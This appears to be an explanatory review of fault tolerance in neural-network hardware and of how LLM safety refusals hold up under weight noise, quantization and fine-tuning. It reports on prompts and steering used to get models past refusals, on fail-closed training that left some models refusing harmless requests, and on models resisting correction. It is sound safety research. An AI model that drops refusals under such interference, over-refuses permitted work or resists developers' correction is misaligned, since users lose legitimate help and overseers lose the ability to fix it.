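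### Checksums on matrix products

Checksums, such as the row sums of a matrix product, catch errors in arithmetic, which memory codes can't. For two matrices with *M* × *K* and *K* × *N* entries, the product takes *MKN* multiplications and the check about *MK* + *KN*, so the extra share is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M}$$

The check adds very little arithmetic when *M* and *N* are in the thousands. But when a language model writes one token for one user, it multiplies a single row of numbers, so *M* is 1 and the check takes as much arithmetic as the product. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) measured an overhead of about 6 to 13% for running models, averaged over groups of 1 to 64 simultaneous requests. Lei and colleagues measured at most 2.6% in training, where machines process much larger batches.

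Altenbernd and colleagues also tested a cheaper check based on a limit that no correct result can exceed. An entry in a matrix product is never larger than the length of its row times the length of its column:

$$|C_{ij}| \le \lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert b_j \rVert$$

For example, a row (3, 4) has length 5 and a column (1, 2) has length about 2.24, so the limit on their product is about 11.2. The actual product is 11. The check would catch a fault that turned 11 into 10^30, but not one that turned it into 10. In practice, a single limit covers the whole matrix, which makes the check even looser.

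In ordinary language models, the looser check kept 99% of the checksum's ability to detect faults, with less than 5% overhead. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model it kept only 55%, because a small error there can send a token to the wrong expert. Both methods missed some faults that changed the model's text.

Checksums miss errors because they must allow for the small difference that rounding leaves between the two sums, and the standard formula for this tolerance breaks down in bfloat16. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the difference in 80 million rows of results from healthy hardware, then set the tolerance to allow about one false alarm per million matrix products.

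| Bit flipped in one result | Share the checksum detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent bit | 76% |
| Sign bit | 78% |
| One of the three lowest digit bits | 0% |

The detector missed the 90% target for exponent bits that Khosla had set before collecting any data. Missing flips in the lowest digits matters less, since they change a number by about 3% at most. But defective chips often make small errors. Khosla notes that a checksum raised no alarm on 14 of the 15 faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested.

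### Running a model twice, or asking several

Running a calculation twice and comparing the results catches almost any fault that affects only one run, including small ones that a checksum misses. This works because computers can repeat a calculation exactly. When Ma and colleagues fixed the order of operations, all their healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference had to come from a fault.

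Running a network twice to detect errors doubles the computation, and running it three times and taking a vote triples it. To catch an altered weight, the second run must also use a separate copy of the weights.

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they make the same mistakes. If training left some requests that the model should refuse but doesn't, every copy will fail to refuse them. A vote among three copies protects against a fault in one machine but not against mistakes they all make.

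Using different models might help more. If three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on only 2.8% of questions. But real models learn from overlapping data, often with similar methods. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

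When two of three models are wrong, they outvote the correct one if they give the same wrong answer, which would happen in 60% of such cases at the measured rate of agreement. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but large, accurate models had highly similar errors even across companies and architectures. Adding more voters soon stops helping, as it does with neurons that share noise.

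### Saving energy by accepting noise

Engineers can also use fault tolerance to build chips that need less energy. In an analog chip, the electrical conductance of a device represents a weight. The current through the device equals the input voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. The combined current gives a unit's total, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, without logic gates. But conductances vary and drift, and heat changes them further. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how training with noise, including noise that changes with temperature, can offset such errors.

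In 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described an analog chip with 35 million such devices that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. A speech recognition network with 45 million weights, spread over five chips, was nearly as accurate as the same network in software. The V100 graphics processor that Carlsmith discusses performs about a third of a trillion operations per second per watt at full power. This difference of nearly forty times overstates the energy savings, because the V100's operations are more precise.

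Brain-like chips can also save energy without accepting noise. NorthPole, a brain-inspired IBM chip that Dharmendra Modha and colleagues described the same year, uses exact digital arithmetic. It classified 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics processor made with comparable technology. Much of its advantage comes from keeping the weights next to the circuits that use them, as brains do.

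McCourt and colleagues propose saving energy by running digital chips at lower voltage. Cutting the voltage by 30% halves the switching energy but makes errors common. Their chip would detect these errors with remainders, as the grid code does. For example, 23 × 45 is 1,035. Divided by 7, 23 and 45 leave remainders of 2 and 3, which multiply to 6, and 1,035 also leaves a remainder of 6. If a flipped bit turns the result into 1,051, the remainder is 1, which reveals the error. In one example, the checking circuits add only a few percent to the arithmetic. Correcting the error in hardware could take more circuitry than the arithmetic itself, so the chip would discard the result, and the model has learned to tolerate missing results.

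McCourt and colleagues only simulated the faults of such a chip and haven't measured any energy savings. A model uses less energy overall only if the savings per operation outweigh the lost capacity. A model with a useful capacity of 40% needs 2.5 times as many weights to match an ordinary one, so if each operation takes half the energy, the model uses 25% more energy in total.

### The methods side by side

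| Method | Faults it covers | Overhead | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with dropped weights | Missing numbers at random | More training data and lost capacity | Fault types and rates not met in training |
| Limits on activations | Very large values | 14.3% more time in attention layers | Wrong values within the limits |
| Weight rotation | Bit flips in the main layers' weights | Up to 0.6% more storage, 0.5–14% more time | Embeddings, normalization weights and step sizes |
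| Codes for value ranges | Memory errors that change a value greatly | No added storage, but a new memory circuit | Small errors, and repairs are approximate |
| Real-number code | Wrong weights and wrong arithmetic | About a fifth of one layer's freedom, slow repair | Tested on single layers of small networks |
| Keyed parity | Up to 12% wrong bits in fragile layers | No added memory, slight changes to other weights | Errors in the parity, and knowledge tests in language models |
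| Checksums | Wrong matrix products | About 6–13% more time when running models | Errors as small as rounding |
| Limit on matrix products | Very large errors in matrix products | Under 5% more time | Routers in mixture-of-experts models |
| Full duplication | Faults that affect only one run | About 100% more computation, or 200% with a vote | Mistakes that all copies share |

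## Whether safety training survives damage to the weights

Engineers mostly judge methods for protecting networks from weight damage by measuring accuracy or perplexity. A damaged language model can do well on both and still answer requests it should refuse, so safety-trained behavior needs separate tests.

### Counting harmful answers

The usual test is to send a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. The result depends on the counting method. The quickest method searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and treats any reply without one as harmful, so gibberish counts as a harmful answer. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), this search also counted replies as refusals when a model with no safety training repeated parts of its instructions.

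Other researchers use a second language model to judge each reply. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, applied two such judges and a phrase search to the same replies. In one test they stored the weights of Qwen2-7B, and the numbers passing between its layers, in four bits each. The model could barely write, and its perplexity rose from 7.6 to over 3,000. One judge found no harmful answers, the other found 72%, and the phrase search counted 100%, so these counts mean little once a model has stopped making sense.

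A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so careful experiments also include harmless ones, especially those that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program.

Even a good test of refusal covers only a small part of what people mean by alignment. An aligned system should also be honest, respect the limits its users set and not pursue its own goals while working unsupervised. A damaged model could refuse every harmful request in the test and still fail in all of these ways, and experiments on damaged weights rarely test for any of them.

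### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues measured how far they could move a model's weights in a random direction before it stopped refusing. They tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, one each from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each one they drew a random direction *d* and scaled it layer by layer, so that its part for layer *i* was as large as the layer's own weights *θ_i*:

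$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. They then moved the weights by *α* times this direction and measured *S*, the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model answered:

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha\hat d)$$

At *α* = 0.1, the change to each layer is a tenth as large as the layer itself, so a typical weight of 0.02 moves by about 0.002. The tests used values of *α* from −0.5 to 0.5 because larger changes broke the models completely.

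All four models kept refusing while *α* stayed within a range around zero, and stopped almost at once outside it. Peng and colleagues call this range a safety basin. They found the same pattern when a language model judged the replies and when they used a different set of requests. A LLaMA2 model with 13 billion weights had a wider basin than the one with 7 billion.

A model can be dangerous when damage has pushed it outside the basin but has not yet caused general collapse. LLaMA2-7B kept writing fluently up to about *α* = ±0.4. At *α* = −0.25 it solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but began to answer a request about computer viruses that the intact model refused. This is somewhat like the patients whose intellect survived brain damage that changed their conduct. At *α* = +0.25 it refused the virus request but called the arithmetic problem unclear. These are single examples, but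 they suggest that random damage of the same size can harm either conduct or ability.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues averaged the margin of safety over the tested range and called the result the VISAGE score:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[100 - S(\alpha)\right], \quad \text{counting only points where } S(\alpha) < 100$$

The scores were 90.4 for LLaMA3, 85.3 for LLaMA2, 82.0 for Mistral and 77.4 for Vicuna. The four models barely differed on an ordinary test of the intact models, in which each answered at most 2.5% of 520 harmful requests.

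VISAGE measures a basin's depth better than its width. Suppose one model refuses everything while *α* is within 0.1 of zero and answers everything beyond that, and another does the same with a limit of 0.4. The formula leaves out the points where *S* has reached 100, so both models score 100, although the second tolerates four times as much damage. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately.

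Some of this robustness comes without training, from the system prompt, a short text of standing instructions that developers usually place before every conversation. An earlier Mistral model scored 74.1 with its own system prompt, 20.8 with none and 85.7 with LLaMA2's, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. Random changes to the weights can also make a model safer. LLaMA2 answered four of six prompts that other researchers had written to get around its refusals, but some slightly altered copies of it answered fewer.

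The basin is good news for anyone worried about ordinary faults, because it needs no extra parts or computation. Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve and each group of 128 weights shares a step size. Rounding them to 8 bits then changes the layer by about 0.6% of its size, and rounding to 4 bits by a little over 10%. Both changes are small compared with the range that Peng and colleagues tested. (A flip that turns one weight into 10^38 is far outside any basin.)

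Later work found that a basin's width depends on direction. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and called the difference the alignment direction. The basin was wide along this direction and narrow along directions that came from training on harmful examples. Nearly any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost at right angles, so although Yang and colleagues stress that the harmful directions are almost at right angles to the alignment direction, this does not set them apart. Random directions are too, and Peng and colleagues found those fairly safe, so the basin can be narrow along only a small minority of directions.

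### Rounding and noise

Liu and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways and measured its harmful answers and its average accuracy on 11 general tests. In their experiment, activations are the numbers that pass between layers, and activation noise is given as a percentage of their normal variation.

| Damage | General accuracy | Harmful answers, first judge | Harmful answers, second judge |
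|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% |

Rounding only the weights to 4 bits is the most worrying case. Developers often do it to save memory, and here it lowered general accuracy by only 2.5 points while doubling the share of harmful answers. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably have accepted the smaller model. Under heavier damage, ability and refusal declined together, so users would be more likely to notice a problem.

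The study's second model, Qwen2-7B, behaved differently. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed its rate of harmful answers only slightly, from 30% to about 28%, and moderate noise also had little effect. But it had much less safety to lose, since even before the damage it answered three times as many harmful requests as Llama-3.

Refusal can also depend on a small part of a model, according to *SafeEvo* (2026) and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), so damage concentrated there could do far more harm than its size suggests.

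### Loss of safety through further training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a narrower task. Unlike random noise, fine-tuning moves the weights in a consistent direction, so many small changes add up instead of cancelling out.

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, then sent them 382 harmful requests.

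| Model | Harmful answers before | After harmless fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 21.4% | 0% |

Refusal wasn't the only behavior to suffer. On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Qwen's score dropped from 56.3% to 44.5%.

Harmless data don't always do this much damage. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 1,000 clean examples, it answered only 2.4% of harmful requests. When 5% of the examples were harmful, it answered 16.4%. The amount and type of training probably explain much of the difference between the 2.4% and the 21.4% in the table.

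Fine-tuning can also leave a model less tolerant of later damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on 3,000 random examples from the same harmless collection. Qwen's VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, and Llama's fell from 67.7 to 52.8. Up to about half of each drop may reflect lower safety before any damage rather than less tolerance of damage, because the fine-tuned models also answered 7 to 11 percentage points more harmful requests with undamaged weights.

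The examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, did the most harm. Many called for a short answer where the model would normally give a long one. Training on them pushed the model back towards its behavior before safety training. Bach and colleagues therefore skipped such examples while training Qwen on four tasks in a row. Averaged over the four stages, 10.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 36.7% under ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of ability on the tasks. Selecting the examples added 51% to the computation.

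Two other remedies seem to need less. Peng and colleagues found that adding an equal number of safe examples kept a model inside its safety basin even when the rest of its training data were harmful. Yang and colleagues penalized weight changes that moved away from the alignment direction. With 5% harmful data, the penalty reduced harmful answers from 16.4% to 2.0% and slightly raised accuracy on the new task.

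Safety can also be partly repaired after fine-tuning. In the 2025 experiment, Bach and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models to assign lower probability to harmful text while limiting changes in their other behavior. They argue that fine-tuning shifts safety into less influential parts of a model without erasing it. They found that fine-tuning barely changed which harmful texts a model rated least likely, but did change which ordinary texts it rated least likely. This evidence is indirect, because a model could rank harmful texts the same way and still no longer refuse to produce them.

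The repair was also incomplete. In a harder test, the researchers tried to steer Llama-3.1 past its refusals. The repaired model gave harmful answers 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 78% for the fine-tuned model without repair.

### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the size and direction of a change are considered, because safety training can be robust to noise and still fragile under fine-tuning. Small random changes to the weights mostly cancel out and leave the trained behavior intact, while large ones destroy it. Fine-tuning can destroy it with a much smaller total change, because it pushes many weights in directions that affect the same behavior.

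The results on random damage are harder to reconcile. Peng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Peng's group found that it had the highest VISAGE score of their four models and that its safety collapsed suddenly at the edge. Liu's group found that harmful answers rose steadily with noise, starting at the lowest level they tried.

The choice of requests may explain part of this. Suppose a model refuses when the score of a refusing reply beats that of a complying one by a margin *m*, and damage shifts the difference at random by a typical amount *s*. The chance that the model answers a harmful request is then

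$$P(\text{answer}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Typical shift *s* | Answered if *m* = 3 | Answered if *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost never | 2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 7% | 31% |

A list of blunt requests that the model refuses by a large margin would give a flat basin, while a list with many borderline requests would give a slope. The intact Llama-3 answered 0.4% of the requests on Peng and colleagues' list and 10.7% of those on Liu and colleagues' list, so the second list probably has more borderline requests.

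The experiments also differed in their system prompts and noise. Peng and colleagues ran Llama-3 with LLaMA2's protective system prompt, which raised its VISAGE score from 81.1 with no system prompt to 90.4. They scaled the noise to the size of each layer's weights, while Liu and colleagues added the same noise everywhere, which disturbs layers with small weights more. Liu and colleagues give no unit for their noise levels, so nobody can place them on the *α* scale. A fair comparison would need the same requests, system prompt and noise.

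Researchers also disagree about whether the basin is specific to safety. Peng and colleagues found that scores on three knowledge tests changed gradually with *α* and sometimes peaked away from zero. Chen and colleagues added noise to models of similar size and found that safety, general knowledge, mathematics and programming all stayed level at first, then collapsed. This matters because damage produces capable but unsafe models only if refusal fails before ability does. LLaMA2's fluent answers outside its basin show that this happens in at least one model.

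### The price of redundant refusals

Concentrating refusal in a few places makes safety training efficient. *SafeEvo* reports that changing only the weights linked to refusal in Llama-3-8B left 5.5% of answers harmful, compared with 20.3% after changing the same number of random weights. But it also means that few other weights can take over if those are damaged. Researchers have tried several ways to make refusal more robust without adding weights to the finished model.

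The approach that Liu and colleagues chose rewards weights whose neighbors are also safe. Ordinary training calculates the gradient at the model's current weights. Their method, zeroth-order refinement, estimates it from two disturbed copies instead. If *v* is a random direction, *β* a small distance and *f* the training loss, the estimate is

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

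If the loss is 2.1 on one side of the current weights and 1.9 on the other, the weights move towards the second side. Over many random directions, this lowers the loss both at the current weights and, on average, near them. The aim is to shrink the robustness gap, the average loss of slightly disturbed copies minus the loss of the undisturbed model.

Liu and colleagues put Llama-3 through 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then 10 steps of refinement in the layers most sensitive to damage. The refinement added 13% to the training time and needed about a third of the memory.

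| Damage | Harmful answers, original model | After ordinary safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

These figures come from the first judge. The ordinary training produced most of the improvement and nearly all of the small loss in general accuracy, from 67.8% to 66.5%. Refinement reduced accuracy very little, but it achieved little on its own.

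Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, build in redundancy more directly. An electric lock that opens when the power fails is fail-open, and one that stays locked is fail-closed. They argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, because losing one internal pattern of activity can be enough to disable it. Their training works in rounds:

1. Find a pattern of activity on which the model's refusals currently depend.
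2. Block that pattern, along with all the patterns from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests without them, while keeping its replies to ordinary requests close to the original ones.
4. Repeat.

After ten rounds, all the patterns are available again. Coalson and Hong then tested five models with six kinds of prompts meant to get around refusals. They also counted replies to 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

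| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% |

The models answered 1.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 2.1 to 11.1% under four other defenses, although the difference from the best of them was within the margin of error. Accuracy on general tests fell by about half a percentage point on average. Each round took only about 10,000 training examples. The main drawback was excessive caution, which varied greatly between models. Llama2-7B went from refusing about a quarter of the harmless requests to more than half.

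A further test on Llama3-8B supports the claim of redundancy. When Coalson and Hong blocked all ten patterns in the finished model, it answered only 1% of harmful requests. A version trained by blocking only the newest pattern in each round answered 97%. Repeatedly blocking every pattern found so far apparently forced the model to build real backups, while blocking one at a time let it keep relying on the others. The ten patterns don't contribute equally, however. Only five made the model noticeably more likely to refuse when the researchers switched them on alone, and the last five were barely active on harmful requests.

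Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, apply a similar idea to individual units and call it distributed safety alignment. They rank units by how much each contributes to refusal and switch off the top 8,000 throughout a short period of extra training, so the model has to learn to refuse with the rest. They also switch off a random 15% of the remaining units at a time (dropout) so that refusal doesn't come to depend on a new small group. They switch all the units back on after training.

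After losing the units that matter most for refusal, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 279 of 313 harmful requests, while the retrained model answered nine. The damaged retrained model still solved 82% of mathematics problems, so it wasn't just refusing everything or writing nonsense. Finding the units and retraining took about 16 minutes, and the finished model runs at its normal speed. Its scores on science and mathematics questions rose, probably because the training included reasoning examples.

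Much of this improvement again came from the extra training itself. When trained without the deliberate switching-off, without the dropout, or without either, the model answered 21 to 38 harmful requests after the same damage. Redundancy training reduced that to nine, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the drop from 279.

### Damage that training didn't include

A method can look robust because its designers tested it on the kind of damage they had used in training. Xie and colleagues also tried three kinds of interference with refusal that were not used in training.

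| Model | Type of interference | Harmful answers before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | First | 238 of 313 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Second | 87 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Third | 299 | 289 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Third | 133 | 17 |

The retraining protected Qwen almost completely against two types of damage but hardly at all against the third, although it protected the LLaMA model well against that type. It also failed for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images. With its most important refusal units removed, LLaVA answered 243 of 313 harmful requests with images before the retraining and 231 after. A developer would have to test each model against each kind of damage.

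The other methods have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues chose which layers to refine by how badly rounding and noise affected them, then tested mainly with rounding and noise. Coalson and Hong tested mainly with prompts, and blocking an internal pattern resembles neither rounding nor a flipped bit. McCourt and colleagues found that models trained with missing numbers tolerated little more than the fault rate used in training.

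### Behavior that resists correction

Developers also need to change a model's behavior on purpose, for example when it refuses legitimate medical questions or has learned a mistaken rule in training. Redundancy that preserves good refusals would also preserve bad ones. Llama2-7B may be an example. After fail-closed training, it began to refuse harmless requests that its developers would probably want it to answer. If they tried to correct this, its several backup mechanisms might restore the excessive caution.

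Language models already show some resistance to change. In 2024, Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed a theory of "elasticity", which holds that models resist safety training and tend to return to their earlier behavior when trained further. Larger bodies of training data have a stronger pull on a model, and the text from which a model first learns is vastly larger than its safety data. Bach and colleagues, whose 2026 work is partly based on this theory, found some support for it, because the examples that weakened safety most also moved models closest to their original behavior. Here the behavior that tends to persist is unsafe. A method that made safe behavior equally hard to change would solve that problem, but developers would then face the same resistance whenever they wanted to change it.

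It is unknown how much extra training a developer would need to revise hardened refusals. Coalson and Hong, like Xie and colleagues, measured how well refusals survive interference, but not how hard they are to revise. The extra work may be small for a developer who keeps a copy of the weights from before the hardening. They could correct that copy and harden it again, and by Xie and colleagues' timings the hardening would take minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. The extra work would be larger for someone who has only the hardened version, such as a hospital that adapts a published model to its own needs.

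Correction is also harder if nobody notices the mistake until after the hardening, or if the mistake affects how the model responds to attempts to change it. A model that resisted all retraining would be very robust to corruption, but its developers could not fix an error in what they had taught it.

Error-correcting memory protects the weights from memory errors without making them harder for a developer to change deliberately, because it preserves whatever version was last stored. It does not protect against fine-tuning or rounding.
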